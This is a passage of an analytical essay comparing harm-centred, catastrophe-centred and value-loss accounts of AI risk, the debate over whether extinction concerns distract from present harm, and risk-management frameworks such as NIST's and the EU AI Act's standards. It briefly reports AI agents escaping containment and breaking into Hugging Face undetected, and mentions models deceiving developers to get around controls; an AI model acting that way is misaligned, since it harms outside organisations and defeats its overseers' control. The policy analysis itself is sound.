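Safety engineers have long studied near misses because their causes often resemble those of accidents. Airlines, for example, collect reports from pilots who almost collided. The harm-centred account can easily include this practice when the injury is familiar, as it is in an aircraft collision. After an AI escape, an investigator has to decide which imagined accident nearly happened. The OECD's category of "AI hazard" doesn't settle this, because it covers any event that could plausibly lead to a listed harm.

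Laws that focus on catastrophe can also miss warning signs. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, an incident qualifies mainly when a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer whose agents broke into another company openly, without hurting anyone, could argue that it had nothing to report, even though the law is meant to prevent disasters nobody has yet seen.

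Organisations that judge themselves by results tend to learn too little from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people, including NASA staff, to assess a manager whose spacecraft mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions. A value-loss assessment can lead to the same mistake if it records only what the organisation lost. COSO's guidance on monitoring controls is a better model because it counts a failed control as a finding even if the failure has not yet caused a loss.

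How strongly to react depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer $200 million and might prevent a disaster that would cost society $10 trillion. The pause is worthwhile for society if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 1 in 50,000. A developer worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so the pause is worthwhile for the developer only if the reduction is more than 1 in 2,500.

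Society's lower threshold is hard to apply because critics can always describe some route from a strange test result to a disaster, and nobody can measure a reduction in risk of 1 in 50,000. A developer that paused after every odd result would never finish training a model. It would help to agree in advance which events require a pause, as companies already do with capability thresholds. An attack on an outside organisation that the developer failed to notice for a week would be a strong candidate.

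### Deloitte Australia's refund

In 2025 the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the Australian employment department for about A$440,000 (US$290,000). The report reviewed the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

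The department published a corrected version in October, and Deloitte agreed to give up its final instalment, as the Associated Press reported. Australian press reports later put the refund at about A$98,000, or 22% of the fee. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

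The case fits easily into the value-loss account. The department paid for expert work and received work that nobody had checked, while Deloitte lost money and, more importantly, some of its reputation for careful work. COSO's guidance covers this kind of failure where it discusses AI that finds and summarises information. The inexpensive remedy is to have a person open every source before the report goes out. The client can also require disclosure of AI use in the contract and refuse to pay for invented evidence. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought that Deloitte should return the whole fee.

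Reputation gives a consultancy a strong motive to fix errors that others notice. But Rudge found the errors only because he knew the field, and a false reference in a confidential report might never be noticed. The buyer and seller can also settle the matter with a refund without considering the jobseekers, who were not party to the contract.

On the harm-centred account, the report did the academics and the judge a small wrong by attributing to them words that were not theirs. The report's purpose raises a larger concern. The invented quotation appeared in its account of a court case about Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme in Australia that had unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. If officials had relied on a false statement of the law, people with very little money could have lost payments, though no public evidence shows that this happened. Someone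 who holds this account would therefore judge the incident minor so far and ask the department to check whether any decision relied on the errors.

The department's assurance about the recommendations doesn't establish how reliable they were. Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. The recommendations may still be right, since authors often know a conclusion before they look for a citation. But a government that buys independent advice is paying partly for reasons it can check, and here the reasons were added after the conclusions. The harm-centred account doesn't obviously cover that loss if every jobseeker is treated correctly in the end.

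On the catastrophe-centred account, the incident has almost no significance. At most, it is a reason for some scepticism about promises that people will check AI-written safety assessments, since a large firm with professional staff let invented evidence through. Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about a gradual loss of human influence, might add that officials have less control over policy when they can't tell whether advice has a basis. One bad report is very weak evidence for either concern, but the evidence would be stronger if auditors found the same fault across many departments.

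### Disagreements about facts and about what matters

The table gives the loss each account would record, with its seriousness and the next step.

| Incident | Harm-centred account | Catastrophe-centred account | Value-loss account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | Privacy, dignity and safety of the people shown. Very serious. Remove the images and compensate the victims. | No catastrophe. Weak evidence of a careless developer. Check its other safeguards. | Lawsuits and market access for the owner, small beside its profits; women's part in public life for society. Restrict the tool. |
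| Hugging Face break-in | Security of one company and its users. Modest. Find out what the agents reached and repair the damage. | Little direct loss. Very serious as a warning. Pause, investigate and improve containment. | Time and reputation for OpenAI; confidence in AI testing for society. Serious once public. Fix the controls. |
| Deloitte report | False statements about a few people; possible harm to jobseekers. Minor so far. Check decisions that relied on it. | Almost nothing. Look for the same fault in safety assessments. | Money for the department, reputation for Deloitte, and advice that a government can check. Moderate. Verify every source. |

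Some of the disagreements would disappear if everybody accepted the same facts. Better data could show how many of the Grok images were non-consensual, and the regulators' findings should establish whether X broke its duties. The department can find out whether officials used the false references. Repeated tests can show how often agents escape, though not how often an escape would end in disaster.

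Other disagreements would remain. People with complete records of X's traffic could still disagree about whether a gain in engagement can make up for part of a woman's humiliation. Even if every jobseeker was treated correctly, people could dispute whether the invented references took anything from the public. And two people who agreed on the probability of an AI disaster could disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on preventing it or on helping people whom strangers have already undressed online.

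The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse in the Hugging Face case. One person may dismiss the break-in because she thinks AI agents will never be able to cause a disaster. Another may think they could, but that present victims should come first however likely a disaster is. Both want OpenAI to repair the damage and move on, but only the first would have a reason to change her mind after a second, worse escape.

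## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harm?

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics soon replied that such warnings draw attention away from people AI is already harming. This is known as the distraction argument, and it assumes that the harm-centred and catastrophe-centred accounts compete for limited attention. Researchers have since tested parts of that assumption.

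### The argument and the opposite complaint

A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main points in the editorial. The first is that talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued similarly in *Scientific American*, also in 2023, that AI already causes real harm and that this deserves more attention than "end-of-humanity hype".

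The argument that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harm is strongest when it doesn't depend on extinction being impossible. Legislators' time, research grants and trained people are limited. A regulator can test a hiring tool today and help the women it rejects, but nobody knows whether research on future systems will prevent a disaster. Present harm also falls largely on people with little political power, whose claims are easy to postpone. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this "deferred justice" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. A company that warns about future models can also look responsible without changing the products it sells now.

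People who worry about catastrophe complain, in turn, that work on present harm often ends in calls for justice or inclusion that an engineer can't turn into a change to a model. They also complain that it neglects the largest stakes. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, put Bostrom's argument for priority bluntly in 2023 when he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

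"Distraction" could mean that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harm, draw researchers away from it, divert money from it, or lead lawmakers to neglect it. Any of these could be true without the others, so evidence for one is little evidence for the rest.

### Public concern

The best evidence concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. One group read five headlines and short summaries about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the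 tone would be consistent.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The immediate harms included biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

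| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

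Reading the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harm. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

Only the second study's drop of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument. Its corrected P value was 0.051, too close to the conventional limit of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that basis alone. The better reason for doubt is that the larger third study found a slight rise, although it was not an exact repeat because it included no Britons. Still, a simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

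The experiments can't show the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered straight away. In the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi report, participants also judged each danger separately, so they didn't have to trade one off against another, as a newspaper editor does when choosing between extinction and hiring tools for the front page. Participants in the first two studies ranked outcomes as well, but the article gives no figures for those rankings. The control group had read no AI news at all, and any reminder of AI might raise concern about everything connected with it. The results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but they don't measure what editors print or how governments spend their money.

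### Two research communities

Most academic work on these dangers comes from two communities. AI ethics is known mainly for research on present injustice and harm, and AI safety for research on dangers from highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written with whom across 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors came from the same community.

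The division is real, but some of the figures make it look deeper than it is. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to "safety" or "ethics" by counting keywords in the titles and abstracts of their papers, yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Their abstract also reports that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the communities. The detailed results give a similar figure for authors, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write with very many others, as happens in most sciences.

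Safety and ethics researchers are also less far apart than the word "schism" suggests. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs that match a safety researcher with an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

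Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say about the other field. They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety journals, conferences and laboratories. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores placed each paper in one of four groups:

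- **Disengagement** (95.4% of papers): little engagement and little combination.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence** (72 papers): ideas from both fields, but no discussion of their differences.
- **Critical bridging** (59 papers): a discussion of the differences and an attempt to work on a shared problem.
- **Radical confrontation** (32 papers): a direct attack on the other field's positions.

Open hostility is rare in published research. About 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.3% of safety papers. Some of the confrontational ethics papers argue that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harm, while others object that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that existing systems often lack.

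Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't show whether anyone refused. Someone who measures errors in face recognition may have no reason to mention extinction. The scores for the small groups are also somewhat uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not fully independent of the model.

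Both studies show that the communities work apart, but not that one takes resources from the other. Heart specialists and skin specialists also rarely write papers together, and that doesn't mean one group is taking the other's patients. But the two fields share problems, so if neither reads the other's work, they will sometimes solve the same problem twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study how to explain a model's decisions, design tests that measure what they claim to measure, and teach a model human values.

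### Has safety research grown at the expense of ethics?

Changes over time come closer to testing whether concern about catastrophe diverts attention from present harm. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5–7% of each year's papers.

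| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics as a share of the two fields together | 90% | 49% |
| The two fields as a share of all papers | 5% | 12% |

Ethics lost its dominance within five years (third row), which may support the distraction argument, but the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled (first row), which may count against it. These figures can't settle the question, because nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety had not grown. At the general conferences on machine learning and language, where safety grew most, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. This is consistent with some diversion, but it could also mean that those conferences grew faster than the number of ethics researchers.

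As the last row shows, about 88% of the papers at these conferences in 2025 were mainly about topics outside both fields, such as making models more accurate or cheaper to run. The two communities may therefore be wrong to see each other as their main rival, since most of the researchers either could recruit work outside both.

Silva and Oduro's figures also weaken the claim that concern about catastrophe has taken over research. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attempts to make models misbehave, and training models to behave as intended account for 72% of the safety papers. Control of uncooperative systems, deception, tests for dangerous abilities and biological risk together account for only 28 of 2,182 papers. The larger group includes studies of how to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers, which are not obviously a distraction from present harm. However,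 some work in that group may also help prevent a catastrophe, and companies publish much of their work on dangerous abilities outside conferences.

The same data give little support to the complaint that ethics research is too vague for engineers. Silva and Oduro found that 68.5% of ethics papers used automated measurements, and 949 of the 4,226 ethics papers were about privacy, which has a large technical literature. The complaint applies better to broad statements of principle than to the field as a whole.

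All these counts depend on what "safety" means. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition, close to the one in AI companies' safety policies. Of 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, only 27% met this definition, whereas the two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Silva and Oduro classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Under a broader definition, the safety field would look larger from the start and its growth would probably look less dramatic.

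### Whose harm counts as safety

The growth of safety research also matters because governments and companies may give most weight to work called "safety". If they do, research on harms outside that definition will lose influence even if it continues, which is Silva and Oduro's main concern. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of 254 papers in either field that focus on race, three use the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm.

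Silva and Oduro interpret these figures using the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all of humanity. On this view, a danger counts as a catastrophe if it could harm him, while a harm that falls mainly on Black people counts as bias.

Part of the result follows from the method. Silva and Oduro's rules place a paper on social bias in language models in the ethics category unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also recorded each paper's vocabulary and place of publication separately from its category. Abstracts are also short, and the count would miss a paper that discusses race only in its main text. The figures show that safety researchers rarely present their work as protecting particular groups, but not why. An engineer who studies how models store facts, for example,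 may not name any community.

The most telling cases are safety measures that themselves cause harm. Several papers found that toxic-language filters, and training meant to make models better behaved, work badly for speakers of African American English. A filter may remove harmless messages because of the dialect. The papers describe this as an ethics problem, although it is a fault in a safeguard. A company that tests only how much abuse the filter blocks would consider it a success.

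The definition also affects decisions inside companies. Silva and Oduro note that the capability thresholds in most companies' safety policies don't cover discrimination. Under such a policy, a test result on cyberattacks can delay a release, but a result showing worse treatment of Black users usually triggers no action. Exceptions include Nvidia, whose policy sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere, whose policy covers discriminatory outcomes. Companies may deal with discrimination under other rules, but those rules can seldom stop a launch.

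### What developers write down

If talk of catastrophe distracted AI developers from present harm, the documents they write might show it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. It compared the risks in these cards with the 967 that researchers listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

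Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks that developers mentioned and 27% of the incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% and 24%. In the other categories, developers mostly mentioned risks less often than researchers did:

| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' lists | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
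| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

AI that pursues its own goals accounted for less than 1% of developers' mentions. There is no evidence here that fear of a machine takeover had displaced these developers' concern about bias. The harms they missed were mostly fraud, scams and other deliberate misuse. These are present harms, but they are not the kind that research on biased algorithms is best known for, and most are far too small to interest people who worry about extinction.

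A more basic problem is that most developers wrote nothing about risk. Only 14% of the cards had a section on it, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, often because the developer had left the template unchanged. This lack of documentation is a bigger obstacle to getting developers to take present harm more seriously than warnings about extinction are.

The percentages measure mentions, not effort or money. A developer who copies a paragraph about bias from another card adds to the total without testing anything. The incident database undercounts slow harms, which seldom make the news, and can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the table's 4% figure for social and economic harm doesn't show that researchers worry too much about it. The cards also date from July 2024 and come from a site where anyone can publish a model, so they are weak evidence about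 the few companies that build the most capable systems.

### Money and law

Swoboda and colleagues test the distraction argument as philosophers do, by writing out its premises. The argument first claims that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for regulating themselves.
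- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their proposals on future AI.

It then claims that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. For each effect, the authors ask whether it occurs, whether that talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increased worry about extinction, which is more plausible than that the prospect of extinction attracted investors. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates but point out that executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction from AI. Tobacco and energy companies usually defended themselves by playing risks down.

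The argument is mainly about how much governments, foundations and companies spend on reducing each kind of harm, rather than about investors' money, and evidence on that spending is limited. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. The analysis doesn't show what those organisations would have received if catastrophe had drawn less attention. Silva and Oduro write that AI safety gained its position through "political and monetary influence", but they count papers rather than grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their study, though they acknowledge that it may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields.

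A proper test of whether concern about catastrophe takes money from work on present harm would follow individual funders over time. People harmed by hiring tools lose nothing if a foundation moves its money from pandemic research to research on AI catastrophe, but they do lose if a university turns a post in algorithmic fairness into one in AI safety. Totals for each field can't distinguish these cases, so the claim will be neither proven nor disproven until someone traces the grants.

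Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might do as much damage. President Biden's order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians had not forgotten present harm, but they predate California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophe.

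The EU's AI Act contains rules on both catastrophic risk and present harm. The amendments of July 2026 delayed the duties for hiring tools, which was a loss for job applicants, but officials gave practical reasons for the delay. The same amendments banned tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators have therefore acted on both kinds of risk, though the record can't show which other bills they would have passed with the time they spent on catastrophe.

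Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That is a fair reading of the evidence they cite, but they hold the argument's advocates to a demanding test, since hardly anyone could prove what caused a change in political attention. They also have a stake in the dispute, because one of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. To their credit, they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may help people now but do nothing to prevent extinction, so a team with time to work on only one of these problems would have to choose.

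### Winning support through everyday concerns

Some people who worry about catastrophe have concluded that talking about it is politically ineffective. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose campaigning on everyday concerns instead. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to move people to act. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

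Three psychological explanations have been proposed for why people pay little attention to catastrophic AI risk: they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. In polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but they rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when news reports linked suicides to AI chatbots. The timing suggests that the reports prompted the searches, though a single rise is weak evidence on which to base a strategy.

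Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample, because large crowds protested against it although most people had never experienced it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was less remote to people than AI takeover is, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

The proposal reverses the distraction argument by using concern about present harm as a route to policies against catastrophe. If people demand action on AI for the sake of their jobs or their children, politicians will have a reason to stand up to technology companies, and stricter rules of other kinds may follow. The proposal fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people see immediate harm as more likely than catastrophe.

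Public pressure tends to produce the law that people asked for. Parents who are worried about chatbots may get age checks and a ban on certain conversations, neither of which would stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid. Campaigners whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe would have to either persuade the same parents to support a second set of rules or write rules that cover both dangers from the start, such as a duty to report serious incidents. If they hid that aim, they would also risk losing the public's trust once it came out.

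The strategy may not help the people critics first had in mind when they made the distraction argument, either. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that stories about biased AI can seem as remote from daily life as stories about extinction. A campaign that chooses its subjects by how many people they move will favour harms that most voters can imagine happening to their own families. It could therefore choose another present harm over discrimination against a minority.

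## Can one risk-management system serve all three accounts?

Companies and regulators need a working risk-management system before anyone settles which account of AI risk deserves the most attention, and one system would be cheaper to run than three. Europe's experience with technical standards suggests that combining the accounts is difficult. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a policy brief for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares what the Act needs from standards with what international bodies had produced. It finds "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals. The brief doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's views.

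### Why an ISO certificate doesn't settle compliance

According to the brief, the Act needs standards that cover a product's effects on people, while international standards mostly cover how an organisation manages itself. The brief also rules out documents that contain only guidance, including ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but the brief still describes it as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act.

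Suppose the provider of the hiring tool from the earlier example is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. After retraining, the tool still shortlists 40 fewer women out of 5,000 than it would at the men's rate. The firm assesses the effect on applicants, as the standard requires, and expects legal claims of €20,000 a year. Its managers accept any risk that costs less than €100,000, so they accept this one. An auditor could confirm that the firm followed its procedure and renew the certificate. But Article 9 of the Act is about the risk to the women, and the expected cost of legal claims doesn't show whether that risk is acceptable.

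The certificate still has some value, because the Act also requires the firm to have records, named owners and regular reviews. The researchers suggest that European standards could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two vocabularies. An ontology is a formal set of concepts and relations that software can search. Their AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) keeps ISO's word "consequence" for a direct outcome that affects objectives, and adds "impact" for what then happens to individuals, groups, society or the environment. In our example, the legal claims are a consequence and the lost interviews are an impact. A regulator could search a firm's records for risks listed with consequences but no impacts, which would suggest that the firm had considered only the effects on itself.

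The distinction is useful, but AIRO's definitions have a gap. AIRO defines an impact as the outcome of a consequence. If the tool treats women unfairly while the firm meets all its objectives, strictly speaking there is no consequence, and so nothing that could lead to an impact. AIRO also ties risk to possible harm, so it leaves out the gains that ISO's definition includes.

Golpayegani and colleagues tried the vocabulary on three systems, including one that Spain's interior ministry uses to assess the risk of domestic violence. The trial shows that AIRO can describe such systems, but not that it would help firms assess them better. A shared vocabulary also can't determine how many lost interviews are too many.

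Europe has responded mainly by writing its own standards. According to the JRC brief, the responsible European committee listed 37 standardisation activities for the Act. Some adopt international standards, but European documents, such as the draft prEN 18228 on risk management, will contain most of the general requirements. This approach fits the Act's purpose better, but it has been slow. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the deadline for the standards has passed and the full list has still not appeared. A firm that sells both inside and outside Europe may also have to maintain an ISO system for its customers and a European one for the Act.

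### NIST's framework and its catastrophic risks

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a broader attempt to cover several kinds of loss. It is voluntary, and organisations of any size or sector can use it. It divides possible harms into harms to people, to organisations and to ecosystems, which include the financial system and the natural environment. Most of what the three accounts treat as a loss fits into one of these groups.

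The framework joins the three accounts in a single process with four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" identifies risks in their context, "measure" assesses them, and "manage" sets priorities and responses. A bank can apply all four to biased lending, a data leak and a fault that might disrupt payments across the country. But the framework lists three groups of harm without giving a rule for choosing between them. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. It advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system if catastrophic risks are present, but sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic".

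NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The four functions could stay the same, but a firm that relied on the new text might map its risks carefully without ever considering false election messages or the emissions of its data centres.

In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the government to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They valued its "common language" and flexibility. A process that works with any list of harms is easy for companies to adopt, but it protects only against the harms listed. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*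 announces a version for operators of critical infrastructure, which was still a concept note in April 2026.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, wrote a supplement on catastrophic risk for NIST and users of its framework, which they last revised in February 2023. They advise firms not to ignore a scenario because nobody can yet measure its probability or size. Firms should also consider effects beyond the next year and decide which events would require a new assessment, such as the failure of a safeguard or the early arrival of much more powerful AI. Several features of a system can make a catastrophe more likely, including:

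- a fault that could affect many essential services at once;
- bias that could affect a large part of the population;
- many possible uses beyond the intended one;
- goals that stand in badly for what people actually want.

The supplement also covers human rights. Following the UN's guidance for companies, Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how a system affects rights throughout its life, treating the risk of gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, and giving victims a way to seek a remedy. They connect human rights with catastrophe because small harms to many people can add up to a large one, and because disasters often hit disadvantaged people hardest.

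The connection is much cruder in their scale of impact, which they adapted from NIST's guidance on information security. A threat rates "high" if it could have one severe or catastrophic effect, such as a major financial loss for the firm, a death, or a catastrophe for society. It rates "very high" if it could have several. A fire that destroyed a company's main data centre and caused a major financial loss could therefore get the same top rating as a pandemic. Barrett and colleagues allow firms to use numerical estimates and thresholds instead. That would separate the fire from the pandemic, but the firm would then have to decide how much money equals a death.

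Barrett and colleagues give firms a selfish reason to include harm to society in their risk management, since such harm can also damage their reputation and sales or expose them to liability. This reason weakens as disasters get larger, because a firm's own loss is limited.

### Impact assessments and a shared catalogue

ISO and IEC have also tried to connect their organisational standards to effects on people. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could benefit or harm individuals, groups and society. It covers when to make an assessment, what to record and how to use the results in the organisation's wider risk management.

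An assessment of this kind gives the managers who make the decisions information about patients or job applicants. This connects the harm-centred and value-loss accounts, but the managers still decide how much the information matters. Because ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, it can't require them to stop at any level of harm, and following it wouldn't give a provider the legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act.

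The MIT AI Risk Repository instead brings together risks that others have identified. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classified them in two ways. The first classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after release. The second sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals.

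The repository's main achievement is a common vocabulary for frameworks that use the same words differently. In one framework, "privacy" may mean that a model shouldn't leak its training data, while in another it means freedom from government surveillance. The repository also shows that the average framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 20, so a company that relies on a single framework will probably overlook many risks. Just 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, which matter to anyone who deploys AI agents.

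The repository lists harms of every size together. Slattery and colleagues write that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of the risks, or how one risk affects another. A risk may appear in fifty frameworks because it is familiar, not because it is serious. The Delphi survey of 272 experts later estimated severity for the 24 subdomains, but it didn't estimate the interactions that Kasirzadeh thinks could lead to collapse. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether other people would classify a new risk consistently.

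A company could compare all its risks by expressing them in the same terms. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October bulletin, describes draft guidance that does this for technology risks, from privacy to "super intelligence". Companies would express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives could compare them with other business risks. This helps with allocating a budget, but it can easily leave out harm to outsiders. The disaster in the earlier three-risk example would be the firm's smallest risk in financial terms.

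### Should catastrophe be a separate category?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against any sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harm. They defend a definition on which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. They judge a definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether using it would help reduce harm.

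They first argue that much safety research applies to harms of any size, including methods for making models resist manipulation and for finding out how they work inside. Catastrophes and smaller harms can also have the same causes. For example, a language model's training data can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. Some catastrophes are larger versions of familiar harms, such as a permanent loss of political power that begins with damage to democratic processes.

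In their second argument, they compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only projects that use engineering methods, which leaves out useful work on theory and policy. The third gives automatic priority to preventing future catastrophes, so it will sometimes reject a project that would prevent more harm. It will also tend to exclude experts on present harms from political debate. Researchers who study today's models will have to show that their results apply to future ones, however good the research is. Companies will find it easier to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

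Catastrophic risks might get less attention without a category of their own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority. Work on catastrophe will still come first if it prevents the most harm, though the two philosophers suspect that it won't. They want researchers on catastrophic and other harms to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

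The argument from shared causes is convincing. An AI agent with too much access might leak one customer's file or shut down a whole network, and a single restriction could prevent both. If a company had separate teams for the two kinds of harm, each might assume the other had dealt with the problem.

The comparison of the communities is less convincing, because it assumes that someone can estimate how much harm each project would prevent, and nobody can do this reliably for an unprecedented disaster. A ranking "on merit" then depends largely on the guesses of whoever does the ranking, so reserving part of a budget for catastrophe may be a sensible precaution.

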